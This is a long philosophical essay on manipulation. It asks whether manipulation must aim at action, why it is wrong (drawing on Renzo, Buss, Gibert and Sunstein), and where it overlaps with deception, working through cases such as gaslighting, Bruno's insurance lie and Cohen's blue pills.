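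In 1996 Noggle asked what state of mind a manipulator tries to produce, but some of his opening examples also involve acts. Iago leads Othello so far astray that he murders Desdemona, and Satan tempts Christ to eat when he should be fasting. In another example, an advertiser leads a viewer to think that a car will bring him youth, vigour and sex appeal. Noggle mentions no purchase, though the advertiser surely hopes for one. So a definition in terms of mental states may take the resulting action for granted.

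Gerrymandering raises a different problem. A party redraws electoral districts to pack its opponents' supporters into a few of them. The party gets the result it wants even though, as Noggle points out, this changes nobody's decision. People call this manipulation as well, which seems to contradict the thesis. A defender can reply that the party has manipulated the election rather than the voters. Whitfield's account allows this reply, because he distinguishes manipulating individuals from manipulating committees, institutions and states. One could then say that the party steered the electorate's collective choice without steering any individual voter's.

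### Arguments for the thesis

Pressure is the best evidence for the thesis, because it can change what a person chooses without changing what she believes. *Beyond belief*, an article in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, makes the related claim that people who spread disinformation need not intend to affect what their audience believes, and may aim to change behaviour through mental states that fall short of belief.

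Pressure has to aim at something the target does, because it makes refusing worse for the target, and that gives her a motive to comply only if complying is up to her. A teenager can nag a parent into buying a phone but can't in the same way nag a parent into believing that the phone is worth the money, because people can't take up a belief just to get some peace. (They can *say* they believe it, but saying so is an act.) Years of pressure may well change someone's beliefs, though probably by wearing down her confidence. So the thesis could be true of manipulative pressure. Trickery has no such limit, since one can trick a person into a belief or a feeling as easily as into a purchase.

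The phrase "manipulate someone into" suggests that manipulation has a result, but not that the result has to be an action. We say that someone manipulated a friend *into* lending money or *into* resigning, and the apparent need for an act after "into" seems to give the thesis further support. But the phrase also sounds right with mental states. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, writes of manipulating someone "into liking" a person and "into holding a false belief", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes manipulating relatives "into feeling guilty".

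Another argument starts from the fact that deception is complete once the target has the false belief, whatever she does afterwards. If manipulation is different from deception, one might conclude that a manipulator must aim at something further, most obviously an action.

However, we cannot work out the limits of manipulation from those of deception. The two could differ in some other way, such as in their methods. A manipulator could also aim to produce a feeling, which is neither a belief nor an act.

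### The thesis in modal logic

In *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, Leturc and Bonnet (2020) build the strong form of the thesis into a formal definition. They define manipulation as deliberately *instrumentalising* a victim while making sure to conceal this from the victim, and they use "instrumentalise" only for influence on what another agent does. They also report the objection that defining manipulation as altering people's judgement would make rational persuasion, deception and even coercion count as manipulation.

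They express this in a modal logic, a logic with operators for phrases such as "knows that" and "brings it about that" (the "BIAT" of the title). If i is the manipulator, j is the victim and φ is any statement, the main operators are:

- Eⱼφ: j's actions lead to φ, whether or not j meant them to.
- Eᵈᵢφ: i *deliberately* brings about φ.
- Kⱼφ: j knows that φ.
- Bⱼφ: j believes that φ.

Unlike E, Eᵈ leaves out side effects. In one of their examples, a man deliberately crashes a car to collect the insurance, and somebody dies. His actions led to both, but he deliberately brought about only the crash.

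The core of the definition is then:

Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ)

In words, i deliberately brings about two things together: that j's actions lead to φ, and that j does not know that i deliberately brought this about. The full definition has eight versions. The victim may act deliberately or not, the manipulator may want the victim to do something or to refrain from it, and the concealment may concern what the victim knows or what the victim believes. (Each version also has a term for whatever else i is deliberately bringing about at the time.)

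Leturc and Bonnet apply this to a seller who tells a customer that no better product exists and that he is free to check. The seller may be saying this to build trust so that the customer will buy, or the customer may trust him and buy without the seller having deliberately influenced him. The customer can't tell which is happening, so even if the seller deliberately got him to buy, the customer doesn't know it. If the seller did deliberately get him to buy, and also meant to keep him from knowing it, the formula is satisfied, with φ standing for "the customer buys the product".

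Both the victim's action and the concealment are inside the operator Eᵈᵢ, so the manipulator must mean to bring about both. If the seller was not trying to hide the plan, and the customer fails to notice it only because he is tired, this is not manipulation. The action must also happen, because in this logic anything someone deliberately brings about is true. The formula therefore defines successful manipulation, and a seller whose customer walks away does not satisfy it.

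One type of deception has almost the same formula:

Eᵈᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢBⱼφ)

The only change is from "j's actions lead to φ" to "j believes that φ". This is a very exact way to state the idea that manipulation is about action and deception is about belief. Leturc and Bonnet's example is someone who spreads rumours on the stock market and hides the strategy behind them.

The change also makes a logical difference. j can believe φ when it is false, but if j's actions lead to φ, then φ is true. Leturc and Bonnet use this to prove a version of the old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. If i deliberately gets j to commit a theft, then i's actions have led to a theft, but i can get j to believe that there has been a theft when there has been none.

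The definitions do not fit ordinary usage very well. The formula for deception doesn't require φ to be false, so a person who secretly brings a friend round to a true belief has deceived him. The fit is worse for open influence. If j acts deliberately, and i also makes sure that j knows what i is doing, Leturc and Bonnet call it coercion. Their example is an armed robber, but nothing in the formula represents a threat. In another version of the seller's story, the customer doesn't trust the seller, knows that the seller means him to buy, and buys. This counts as coercion under the formula, although nobody has threatened him. A successful fundraiser who is open about what she is doing would also be coercing her donors.

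Leturc and Bonnet also mention emotional blackmail as a form of manipulation. It does not seem to satisfy their formula, since a threat normally works only if the victim knows about it.

They prove that their logic is sound and complete, which means that its rules yield all and only the formulas valid in it. This proof is not evidence that manipulation must aim at action, because they define manipulation that way from the start.

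### Feelings as an end point

A counterexample to the thesis that manipulation must aim at action would be an influence that is clearly manipulative but aims only at a belief or a feeling. Cohen mentions a possible one in passing. A man called Paul manipulates a woman called Mary into liking him, and liking someone isn't an act. Cohen uses the case to make a different point, that Paul can manipulate Mary and cause her to have false beliefs without deceiving her, because those beliefs are no part of his plan.

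Paul presumably hopes that Mary will do things with him or for him, and if so, at least the weak form of the thesis covers him. But suppose he is about to emigrate and will never see or hear from her again. He can't bear the thought that she dislikes him, so he spends their last evening playing on her pity with sad stories from his childhood, all of them true but irrelevant to why she dislikes him. By the time he leaves, she has grown fond of him, and he wants nothing more from her. It still seems natural to say that he manipulated her. If she later worked out what he had done, she would have much the same complaint as if he had done it to get a loan.

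A manipulator may also aim only to make someone feel guilty. In an example by Kate Manne, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention, and the gifts make them feel guilty. Joan may want them to visit more often, but someone could do the same thing just to make them feel bad.

People also talk about manipulating feelings on a much larger scale. In 2014 Adam Kramer and colleagues published experimental evidence that emotions spread through social networks. Sunstein writes that this alarmed people because they saw that a platform could, if it wanted, make its users sadder, angrier, happier or more forgiving. A company would normally do this to get more attention or sales, so the example is less clear-cut than Paul's. Still, Sunstein calls it manipulating users' feelings without saying what the users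 would then do.

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, goes further and applies the word to doctors who openly prescribe a placebo that helps the patient. This use is much less natural, and a defender of the thesis need not worry about it.

### Gaslighting

Gaslighting is harder to classify. When Irving makes Tonya doubt her own judgement to get her to do X, the strong form covers the case. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes gaslighting without any X, as tricking someone into a faulty view of how reliable her own judgement is. It adds that this may leave her more vulnerable to further manipulation.

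The weak form of the thesis seems to fit most gaslighting. A person who no longer trusts her own judgement is likely to defer to someone else's. A gaslighter who wants this is trying to change how she makes a wide range of decisions, perhaps without having any one of them in mind. The weak form describes a controlling relationship that lasts for years better than the strong form does.

But a gaslighter need not want deference. Suppose a man who shouted at his wife at a party later tells her, calmly and repeatedly, that he never raised his voice and that her memory has been slipping lately. He does it because her self-doubt makes it easier for him not to think of himself as a man who shouts. He isn't trying to get her to do anything. He might want her to drop the subject, but suppose she was never going to raise it. She may well become less confident in her other decisions, but that is a side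 effect, like the death in the car crash. If this is gaslighting, and gaslighting is always manipulation, then even the weak form is false.

The man gets her to believe something false about the party, but he also damages her trust in her own memory, which an ordinary lie about the party would not do. That damage makes "gaslighting" the right word whether or not he wants her to act, so describing him as only deceiving her would be incomplete.

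### Rational manipulation

In the last test case, the manipulator wants the target to believe something true. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes two people, Anna and Bob, who are discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows certain facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to be wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and therefore she avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and gives five conditions for it:

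1. A is trying to persuade B of a thesis X.
2. A believes that X is true and rationally justified.
3. A knows of some accurate information, Y, which B might take as important evidence against X.
4. A deliberately leaves Y out, because it could mislead B into rejecting X.
5. B has no compelling reason to expect A to do this.

The method is rational because Anna uses true premises and good arguments to support a conclusion she thinks is justified. Breakey calls it manipulative because she controls what Bob has to reason with and doesn't want him to notice. The conditions exclude someone who leaves Y out only because time is short, or because she wants to avoid a distraction and doesn't care who wins. They usually also exclude salespeople and politicians, since their audiences expect to hear one side. So the persuaders who most obviously want an action, such as a purchase or a vote, often don't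 count as rational manipulators.

None of Breakey's five conditions is about what B does. Anna may want to influence how Bob votes, but the conditions don't require this, and they could equally apply to an argument about who wrote an anonymous sonnet.

Breakey's reasons for thinking that Anna wrongs Bob also mostly don't depend on action. He appeals to three principles: consent, epistemic autonomy and personal autonomy. Bob would naturally want to decide on the basis of all the evidence he considers relevant, so he can't be presumed to have consented to Anna's strategy, which would not work if she told him about it. Epistemic autonomy means respect for Bob as someone who can think for himself. Only personal autonomy concerns how Bob governs his life. Even if he never acts on what Anna has told him, the complaints about consent and about his reasoning still stand.

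Anna's case is a less convincing counterexample, though, than Paul's last evening with Mary. To justify calling it manipulation, Breakey cites a very broad dictionary definition, which includes controlling something by artful or unfair means. He also classes what Anna does as a form of *epistemic paternalism*, meaning interference with what someone learns in order to improve what they believe, and one might prefer to call it only that.

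Or one might say that Anna is deceiving Bob about her own openness. Breakey notes that people who argue for a view usually present themselves as giving a complete case. If Anna means Bob to think she has done so, she has intentionally given him a false belief, even while leading him to what she takes to be the truth about X. But Breakey's conditions require only that she keep quiet, and she may hope that the question of completeness never occurs to Bob.

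### Whether later choices can save the thesis

A defender of the thesis might reply that beliefs and feelings matter because they shape later choices. Mary would be more likely to help Paul if he came back, Bob may vote differently, and the wife who doubts her memory may start leaving decisions to her husband. This reply is plausible, but it can be read in two ways.

It could mean that the influencer *wants* those later choices. Influencers often do, which is a good reason to prefer the weak form to the strong one. But Paul didn't want them on his last evening, nor did the man who shouted at the party, and nothing seems to guarantee that every manipulator does.

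Or it could mean only that the influence will or could affect later choices. This is true of nearly every influence, because nearly every belief disposes people to choose in some way. Someone who believes that it is raining is disposed to take an umbrella. When Sunstein's mother told her husband that the tests had found nothing serious, she presumably made him more likely to plan next summer's holiday. If that is enough to make her influence action-guiding, then ordinary deception is action-guiding too, and the reply saves the thesis only by making it unable to distinguish ordinary deception from manipulation.

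A defender could take a middle position and count only the states of mind that are especially close to choice, such as desires, preferences, emotions and trust in one's own judgement, but not plain factual beliefs. This would include Paul and the gaslighter and leave out Sunstein's mother, which seems right, and it is close to Whitfield's list. But closeness to choice doesn't really explain the difference. Mary's fondness for a man she will never see again guides almost nothing she does, while a patient's belief about whether he is dying can guide nearly everything he does. The revised thesis also no longer requires manipulation to aim at action, since aiming at certain states of mind would be enough. That is close to Noggle's 1996 view, except that it leaves out beliefs.

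### Whether the counterexamples use the word loosely

The other reply is that people use "manipulation" loosely when they apply it to beliefs and feelings. People certainly do use the word that way. Cohen reports that perhaps the most widely used characterisation covers influence on someone's choices, beliefs or attitudes by means other than coercion or rational persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a recent paper on language models, similarly defines manipulation as influence that shapes a person's "beliefs, emotions, or decisions" by exploiting weaknesses in how they make judgements.

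Some uses of the word are loose, as when scientists manipulate variables or pilots manipulate controls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the evolutionary psychologist David Buss uses "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence". None of these uses is a criticism. But saying that Paul manipulated Mary's feelings is a criticism, and it seems to be the same criticism as saying that he manipulated her into lending him money. Calling this use loose without an independent reason just dismisses the counterexamples. So the thesis seems false of manipulation in the ordinary sense, although it may still be true of pressure.

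A theorist could still stipulate that manipulation must aim at action. Noggle asks whether writers on politics should follow ordinary usage or treat "manipulation" as a technical term for something of theoretical interest. Someone who studies power in Dahl's sense, or who wants software to recognise a seller's tricks, could reasonably restrict the term to influence on action. The case of Paul and Mary would not count against this restriction, because it is a decision about what to study. The definition would probably exclude few cases in practice, since people who manipulate someone's feelings usually want that person to do something.

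## Whose will the steered action serves

Manipulation need not aim at action, but most manipulators want the target to act, and when they succeed, she carries out their plan. If Irving tricks Tonya into doing X, she does X herself, but she does it because he wanted her to. Several philosophers have suggested that manipulation is wrong because it puts one person's choice under another person's will.

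A robber does that too, so the idea needs an account of how manipulators do it differently. Joseph Raz gave a short one in *The Morality of Freedom*. He wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" but perverts the way she decides among them. The robber removes the victim's option of keeping both her money and her life, but she can still reason soundly about the options that remain. Bruno's lie about the risk of theft spoils Ines's reasoning but leaves her options as they were, since she can still refuse the policy and keep her 30.

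Raz's contrast between coercion, which interferes with a person's options, and manipulation, which distorts her reasoning, does not fit emotional blackmail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya if she does Y, she can no longer do Y and keep him as a friend. He has interfered with her options, though few people would call his threat coercion. So it seems that one person can impose his will on another through her options or her reasoning, and that manipulators use both.

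### The target's putative will

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Robert Goodin classed an interference as manipulative if it is both deceptive and "contrary to the putative will of those subject to it". A person's putative will is what we would presume her to want.

Under the condition about the target's will, some harmless deception does not count as manipulation. Friends who lie to get a woman to her own surprise party deceive her, but she would presumably like the party, so by Goodin's test they do not manipulate her. Bruno's 5% lie meets both conditions, because Ines would not want the policy if she knew the real risk.

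It is less clear what the target's will has to be about. Suppose Ines is more attached to her bicycle than she realises, and on reflection would have wanted the insurance even at a risk of 1%. The purchase then suits her, but she presumably still doesn't want salesmen to lie to her. Bruno has manipulated her if the test concerns his method, but not if it concerns the result. Whitfield argues that Goodin's definition conflicts with our considered judgements. His own definition also refers to the target's will, but he means what the manipulator believes her will to be. On this definition, if Bruno thinks he is selling Ines something she doesn't want, it doesn't matter that he is wrong.

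The problem with the condition about deception is more obvious, since a teenager who nags for a phone deceives nobody. But even without that condition, we could not use Goodin's test to determine whose will an action *serves*. People can, for their own purposes, get us to do what we want, and they can thwart our will without having any use for what we do instead.

### Making someone's agency work for another person

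Massimo Renzo's 2025 article *Why Manipulation Is Wrong*, which the encyclopedia discusses at length, explains how one person's action comes to serve another's ends. His account has roughly four steps, which Bruno's lie illustrates:

1. The target keeps her practical agency, meaning her capacity to decide and act on reasons. Ines can still compare costs as well as ever.
2. The manipulator intentionally interferes with her efforts to respond to her reasons. Bruno gives her a risk of 5% to work with when the real risk is 1%.
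3. She falls short, either by failing to do what she has reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. Ines has good reason to refuse, and she buys.
4. Her falling short advances the manipulator's ends. Bruno makes his sale, and it was Ines's own reasoning that got it for him.

Bruno's lie depends on Ines's thinking, since it would fail if she ignored his figure or couldn't multiply. Renzo therefore calls manipulation a special way of using someone as a means. Kant held that we must not treat a person's humanity merely as a means, and he took rational agency to be central to humanity. Bruno uses the rational agency with which Ines runs her life, whereas someone who ducks behind a stranger in a snowball fight uses the stranger's body.

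Claudia Mills had described manipulators differently in 1995. A manipulator, she wrote, is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and a bad reason may work better than a good one. She is describing his attitude, which is to offer whatever will produce the behaviour without caring whether it justifies that behaviour. Her account suggests that he operates the target like a device, whereas Renzo's manipulator needs the target to be more than a device because his plan works only if she deliberates.

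Mills's picture fits more easily than Renzo's in the case of James, who gave his devout cousin Jacques powerful arguments for atheism so that Jacques would kill himself. James used the arguments as levers, as Mills describes. Her actual definition fits less well, because it requires the manipulator to pass off reasons he knows to be bad as good ones, and James's arguments may have been excellent. Renzo has to show that Jacques responded badly to his reasons, which is harder because Jacques reflected carefully and acted on his conclusion. Jacques may have failed to see reasons to go on living that did not depend on God, but James did nothing to hide them.

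How serious this problem is depends on what counts as a reason, and the encyclopedia criticises accounts like Renzo's for leaving this open. If Ines's reasons depend on what she believes about the risk, she responds to them perfectly. She falls short only if they depend on the actual risk. But then the account has trouble with open pressure. When Bruno's nagging is as bad for Ines as losing 25, the facts favour buying, so she is responding to her reasons when she buys. Renzo could say that she buys for the wrong reason, to get rid of Bruno rather than to insure her bicycle. But getting rid of him is a sensible reason once he is there, and it looks wrong only when compared with the reasons she would have had if he had left her alone. Noggle's Mistake Account had much the same difficulty.

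Metz's *Unlearning Agency* describes a kind of manipulation, prominent in cults, that undermines or destroys the victim's sense of self and competence as an agent. Several men in the Heaven's Gate cult volunteered to castrate themselves in accordance with their beliefs. Renzo holds that manipulators exploit a person's capacity to respond to reasons rather than destroy it. That may well be true while a cult is recruiting someone, but it is less plausible for members who have largely lost that capacity.

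### Manipulating someone for her own good

In another of the encyclopedia's cases, unlike those so far, the manipulator and the target have the same ends. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The encyclopedia doesn't specify the tactic, so suppose he falsely tells her that her former partner has already moved in with someone else. She stays away, as she had decided to do.

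Goodin's test is inconclusive here because Tonya wants both to stay away and to go back. If her resolution counts as her putative will, Irving has not manipulated her.

Most people would probably say that Irving did the right thing, or at least a forgivable one. But it would have been better to help her some other way, which suggests that there was something wrong with the lie even if it was justified. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that something counts against it but may be outweighed. This wrong is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, since Irving seems to have supported Tonya's autonomous decision. One answer is that he undermined her autonomy for the moment but enhanced it overall.

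Renzo has to explain how Irving can be using Tonya for *his* ends when he is only trying to help her reach hers. He replies that Irving has made Tonya's happiness his own end and is still imposing it on her, rather than treating her as someone who is free to choose whether and how to pursue her goals.

Chipp-Miller and Davia (2026) argue in *Expressive Action, Meaning, and a New Threat to Deliberative Autonomy* that our motives give many of our actions their meaning, and that well-meaning interventions can take away our opportunities to act expressively. If Tonya stays away because of what her partner did to her, she is standing by her decision. After Irving's lie, she may be staying away only because she thinks she has nobody to go back to.

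*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) helps explain what Tonya has lost. Graff writes about social media algorithms, which may have no intentions at all, but his two conditions for autonomy also apply to her. A person must be able to act for genuine reasons, and the reasons she acts for must cohere with her commitments and life plans. Staying away fits Tonya's plans very well, but her *reason* for staying away is now a falsehood that has nothing to do with why she left.

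Renzo's reply is less convincing if Tonya saw the temptation coming. Suppose she told Irving, "If I start to weaken, tell me anything you like, as long as I don't go back." She has chosen both the goal and the means. Irving's lie interferes with her reasoning just as it did before, but it is hard to see what he is imposing on her. It seems more natural to say that he manipulated her without putting her under his will than to say that he didn't manipulate her. If that is right, Renzo has identified what is usually wrong with manipulation rather than what makes something manipulation.

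### Buss: the target still chooses

In 2005 the philosopher Sarah Buss argued that our duty not to manipulate or deceive each other has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy".

Manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and they usually depend on it. Irving wants Tonya to choose X, and if she does, she has made a choice.

In the second part, Buss argues that an autonomous person would not necessarily refuse to be manipulated. She argues that manipulation and deception are everywhere in human relationships, and are often benign and even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which may require a good deal of manipulation. For example, people who are courting might hide how keen they are or arrange to be where the other person will be, and few of us would want them to stop.

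The encyclopedia offers replies to both parts. One possible reply to the second is that manipulation an autonomous person would accept, such as the kind that goes with courtship, isn't wrongful. This seems fair, but it doesn't explain what makes other manipulation wrongful, and saying that an autonomous person would not accept it only restates the problem.

A defender of autonomy can reply to the first part by adopting a broader notion of autonomy. A person with false beliefs may have authentic values and reason well, but she is less able to achieve her chosen ends, which could count as a loss of autonomy. Non-coercive pressure might reduce autonomy too.

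But an honest mistake does the same damage. If Ines had read the 5% figure in an out-of-date leaflet, she would have bought the same policy and been just as far from what she wanted, but nobody would have manipulated her. A loss of autonomy in this broad sense may explain why Bruno's lie is bad *for* Ines, but not why Bruno has wronged her.

Renzo is in a better position, because he agrees with Buss that the target keeps choosing and makes this the first step of his own account. Ines's reasoning went wrong in both the leaflet case and Bruno's case, but it served someone's purposes only in the second, where Bruno had arranged the error for his own ends. Ines has the same complaint whether we call this a violation of autonomy or, like Buss, reserve that term for the loss of choice.

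### Gibert: the wrong is always some other wrong

A more radical objection is that manipulation is not wrong in itself. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues that manipulating people is wrong only when, and because, it infringes one of their other rights against interference. She calls this the Reductive View, and rejects the idea that manipulators wrong people by impairing or bypassing their practical reasoning.

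Her argument relies on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse and, she thinks, does nothing wrong at all. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes several of them in a reply to her:

- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that after seeing their prices he will pay more for a tie.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he will make risky, bad plays.
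- A business negotiator plays to the ego of the man across the table.

But if the negotiator brings up sensitive information about the man, so that he is too ashamed to negotiate well, she does wrong him. On the Reductive View, she wrongs him because she infringes some other right of his, presumably a right to privacy.

These cases are a problem for Renzo too. The saleswoman interferes with the customer's response to his reasons, and his deliberation serves her ends. If she has done nothing wrong, not even pro tanto, then it isn't wrong in itself to make someone's agency serve one's own ends in this way.

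Parmer makes two replies. The first is that the cases are more controversial than they look. Rugby referees can penalise a player for faking an injury, and some writers on negotiation think the parties should cooperate and not bluff at all. Gibert also mentions a chess player who picks her teeth to distract her opponent. Even if no rule forbids this, the opponent could fairly call her a bad sport.

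His other reply is that manipulation may be wrong *by default*, meaning it is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the objection to it. Knocking people out is usually wrong, but boxers may do it to each other because by entering the ring they give up a right they have elsewhere. Parmer suggests that people who play games or negotiate similarly give up their right not to be manipulated, because the conventions of these activities allow it.

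Gibert anticipated this argument. She argues that if negotiators gave up their right not to have their reasoning made worse, shaming them would be allowed too, and it isn't. Parmer answers that permission is always selective. If I let you into my house and you break down a door, I can't complain that you trespassed, but I can complain about the door. In the same way, the shamed negotiator can complain that his privacy was violated, but not that he was manipulated.

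The boxing comparison shows that permissible cases of manipulation don't refute the claim that manipulation is wrong by default, but it doesn't show that the claim is true.

It also works better for games than for shops. Parmer treats sales like negotiation, but it is less clear that a customer who comes in for a tie has agreed to a contest.

The hardest case for Gibert's view involves dating. Molly and Sue both like Tom. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping that Tom, who isn't tall, will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. This seems wrong, and Gibert's explanation is that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that she has no general theory of such rights, and that it will be hard to find one that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them. He adds that people constantly complain about manipulation itself, and that Gibert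 needs to explain why they are all mistaken.

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, also denies that manipulation is pro tanto wrong. He argues that no single wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. This doesn't establish his conclusion by itself, since every case might still have at least one such feature, so he also needs cases that have none. He offers some candidates, such as using non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes more easily.

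### Comparing the wrong with deception

If Gibert is right about Tom, deception infringes a right of its own and manipulation does not. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, treats the two as much more alike. He argues that, on Kantian grounds, manipulation and lies both deprive people of agency and fail to respect their autonomy. On welfarist grounds, which concern how well people's lives go, both replace a person's own choice with an outsider's, and the outsider probably knows less about her situation. According to The Living Library's *Manipulation As Theft*, he concludes that Kantians and welfarists should both accept a moral right not to be manipulated.

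Renzo's account supports this comparison for lies told to get someone to act. Bruno's lie fits all four steps in that account, so Ines has the same complaint whether she calls it deception or manipulation.

Sunstein's mother, by contrast, had no plan for her husband to carry out when she told him that the tests had found nothing serious. She may still have taken a choice from him, since a man who knows he is dying might spend his last months differently. Mary's complaint against Paul, who played on her pity so that she would like him, doesn't fit Renzo's account either, because she did nothing for Paul. To cover it, Renzo would have to extend his account from reasons for action to reasons for feeling.

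### Who is responsible for the action

People might seem less responsible for a manipulated action if it serves someone else's will. According to the encyclopedia, Todd Long argues much as Buss does in a 2014 essay on information manipulation and moral responsibility. Their arguments suggest that people who act on false information still make their own choices and remain responsible for them, while people whose psychological mechanisms are under someone else's control do not.

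Deceived people remain responsible for what they do as they understand it, and whether that includes the harm depends on the case. If someone swaps the labels on two bottles and a nurse unknowingly injects poison, she is responsible for giving the injection but not to blame for the death. Othello has no such excuse, because killing Desdemona would have been murder even if Iago's story had been true.

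The second half is about direct manipulation, which is much more drastic than nagging. Buckareff (2025) argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that a person under direct manipulation lacks even intentional agency. Tonya, by contrast, acts intentionally when she gives in to a guilt trip. Lies and guilt trips both work through the target's judgement, so the contrast doesn't separate deception from ordinary manipulation.

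It is also doubtful that another person's *will* is what removes responsibility. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, examine views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects our freedom and responsibility. They begin with two cases from Alfred Mele. Over many years, Chuck came to enjoy killing people. Sally is kind until brainwashers give her values like Chuck's overnight, and she kills someone. Sally seems much less responsible than Chuck, and the brainwashers' will seems to explain why.

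But suppose a freak illness had changed Sally's values in the same way. She would seem no more responsible than she does after the brainwashing, although nobody's will was involved. De Marco and Cyr call such natural-force cases the typical problem for these views. The main rival view holds that people lose responsibility because their own capacities are bypassed. The brainwashers' will still matters to Sally's complaint, because an illness could not have wronged her as they did.

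## Where deception and manipulation overlap and where they come apart

Bruno deceives Ines when he tells her that the risk of theft is 5%, and most people would say that he also manipulates her. When he nags her, he manipulates her without deceiving her. Sunstein's mother deceived her husband about his test results, but it would be odd to say that she manipulated him. Taken at face value, these cases suggest that the two concepts overlap but neither contains the other. However, a few philosophers think that all manipulation is deceptive, and others think that all deception is manipulative. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as deception, because some ways of giving people false beliefs hardly seem to be deception.

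### A false belief without a falsehood

In his 2018 article, Cohen imagines a company that sells tranquillisers. It knows that people associate blue with calm, so it makes its pills blue. A rival sells the same drug in orange. Buyers come to falsely believe that the blue pills are stronger, and they buy more of them, as the company intended.

On the traditional definition, the company has deceived its customers, since it has intentionally caused a belief that it knows to be false. Cohen thinks it has not deceived them, because a pill has to be some colour and no colour is truthful or untruthful. He adds the case of a homeowner who wants more than the market price and scents the house with fresh pine after reading that this helps. Buyers overestimate what the house is worth, although they have seen and smelled exactly what they would be getting.

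Cohen explains these cases by distinguishing the content of a judgement from its form. Deceivers supply false content and let the target's judgement work normally. Ines multiplies correctly, but with a number that Bruno made up. The company selling blue pills interferes with the way the buyer judges, so that she draws a conclusion the facts in front of her don't support, even though she has no false information. Cohen calls this non-deceptive manipulation that causes false beliefs.

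On Cohen's view, to deceive people is to *convince* them of a falsehood, not merely to cause them to believe one. The deceiver must communicate something false, and the target must take that falsehood to justify her belief. He understands "communicate" broadly. It includes what a speaker implies, so Mary deceives John even though her remark about Valentino's mononucleosis is true. It also includes gestures with a conventional meaning. In Kant's example, a man who packs a bag in plain view in effect says that he is going on a journey. A company that makes its pills blue communicates nothing by doing so, even in this broad sense.

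The definition excludes quite a lot of what has traditionally counted as deception. Suppose two shops both charge 100 in cash and 103 by credit card. One advertises a surcharge of 3 for using a card, and the other a discount of 3 for paying cash. The second shopkeeper expects people to conclude, wrongly, that his shop is cheaper. Both signs are accurate, so in Cohen's view neither shopkeeper deceives anyone. The same goes for someone who tells the whole truth in so much detail that the listener gets confused, as can happen when a doctor explains the risks of an operation.

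Cohen thinks that even convincing people of falsehoods is not always deception. An official in the British War Cabinet had to produce minutes of meetings that were often incoherent. One general, for example, would say China when he meant Russia. The official wrote down what he judged the ministers had meant. Anyone who took the minutes for a transcript would have acquired many false beliefs. Cohen denies that this was deception, because readers wanted an accurate overall picture and a literal record would have misled them more. But the example may prove less than he thinks, because readers who know what minutes are don't take them for a transcript, so perhaps they never acquired the false beliefs.

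One worry about the blue pill is that the company hides its reason for choosing the colour. Cohen replies that being truthful does not require people to reveal their motives. That is fair, but the worry is also that the company wants customers to have a false belief about the pill and has found a way to give them one.

### Content, form and evidence

Vladimir Krstić rejected Cohen's boundary in 2024. In what he considers the strongest version of the argument for it, an influence is manipulative but not deceptive if it compromises the target's reasoning, and deceptive but not manipulative if it exposes her to misleading evidence that justifies her false belief. Krstić thinks this argument fails and so gives us no reason to abandon the traditional definition, under which the company does deceive its customers.

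It is easy to find cases that make trouble for so sharp a boundary. A caller pretends to be from Ines's bank and tells her that thieves will empty her account within minutes unless she reads out her password. The caller has given her false information and has also frightened her out of checking it. By the argument that Krstić rejects, the call would have to be manipulative and not deceptive, and also deceptive and not manipulative. (Cohen did not go this far himself. In a footnote to the 2018 article he leaned towards treating deception as a kind of manipulation, so he was only trying to separate it from the other kinds.)

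Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, discusses a case that resembles the blue pill. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of belladonna to dilate their pupils, because large pupils were thought beautiful. People's pupils dilate most when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating, and Krstić argues that the women looked more attractive because they gave a false impression of being aroused. He counts this as deception because the function of dilating the pupils was to mislead. Neither a large pupil nor a blue pill states or implies anything in Cohen's sense. If Krstić is right about belladonna, the company deceives people even though it communicated no falsehood, because it uses the colour to sell pills by misleading people about their strength.

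In *Deceiving versus manipulating*, Fallis (2024) agrees with Cohen that people can intentionally cause false beliefs without deceiving anyone, and thinks this happens even more often than Cohen suggests, especially online. But he argues that Cohen's definition excludes clear cases of deception, and he defines deception in terms of evidence instead. Wehofsits similarly requires that the deceiver provide evidence she believes to be fake or insufficient, and that the target form the belief on the basis of that evidence.

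Cohen's definition seems to exclude too much. Suppose a fugitive walks backwards through the snow to send his pursuers the wrong way. This is surely deception, but he isn't communicating with them, and footprints, unlike packing a suitcase, have no conventional meaning. An account based on evidence counts this as deception because the footprints are misleading evidence of where he went.

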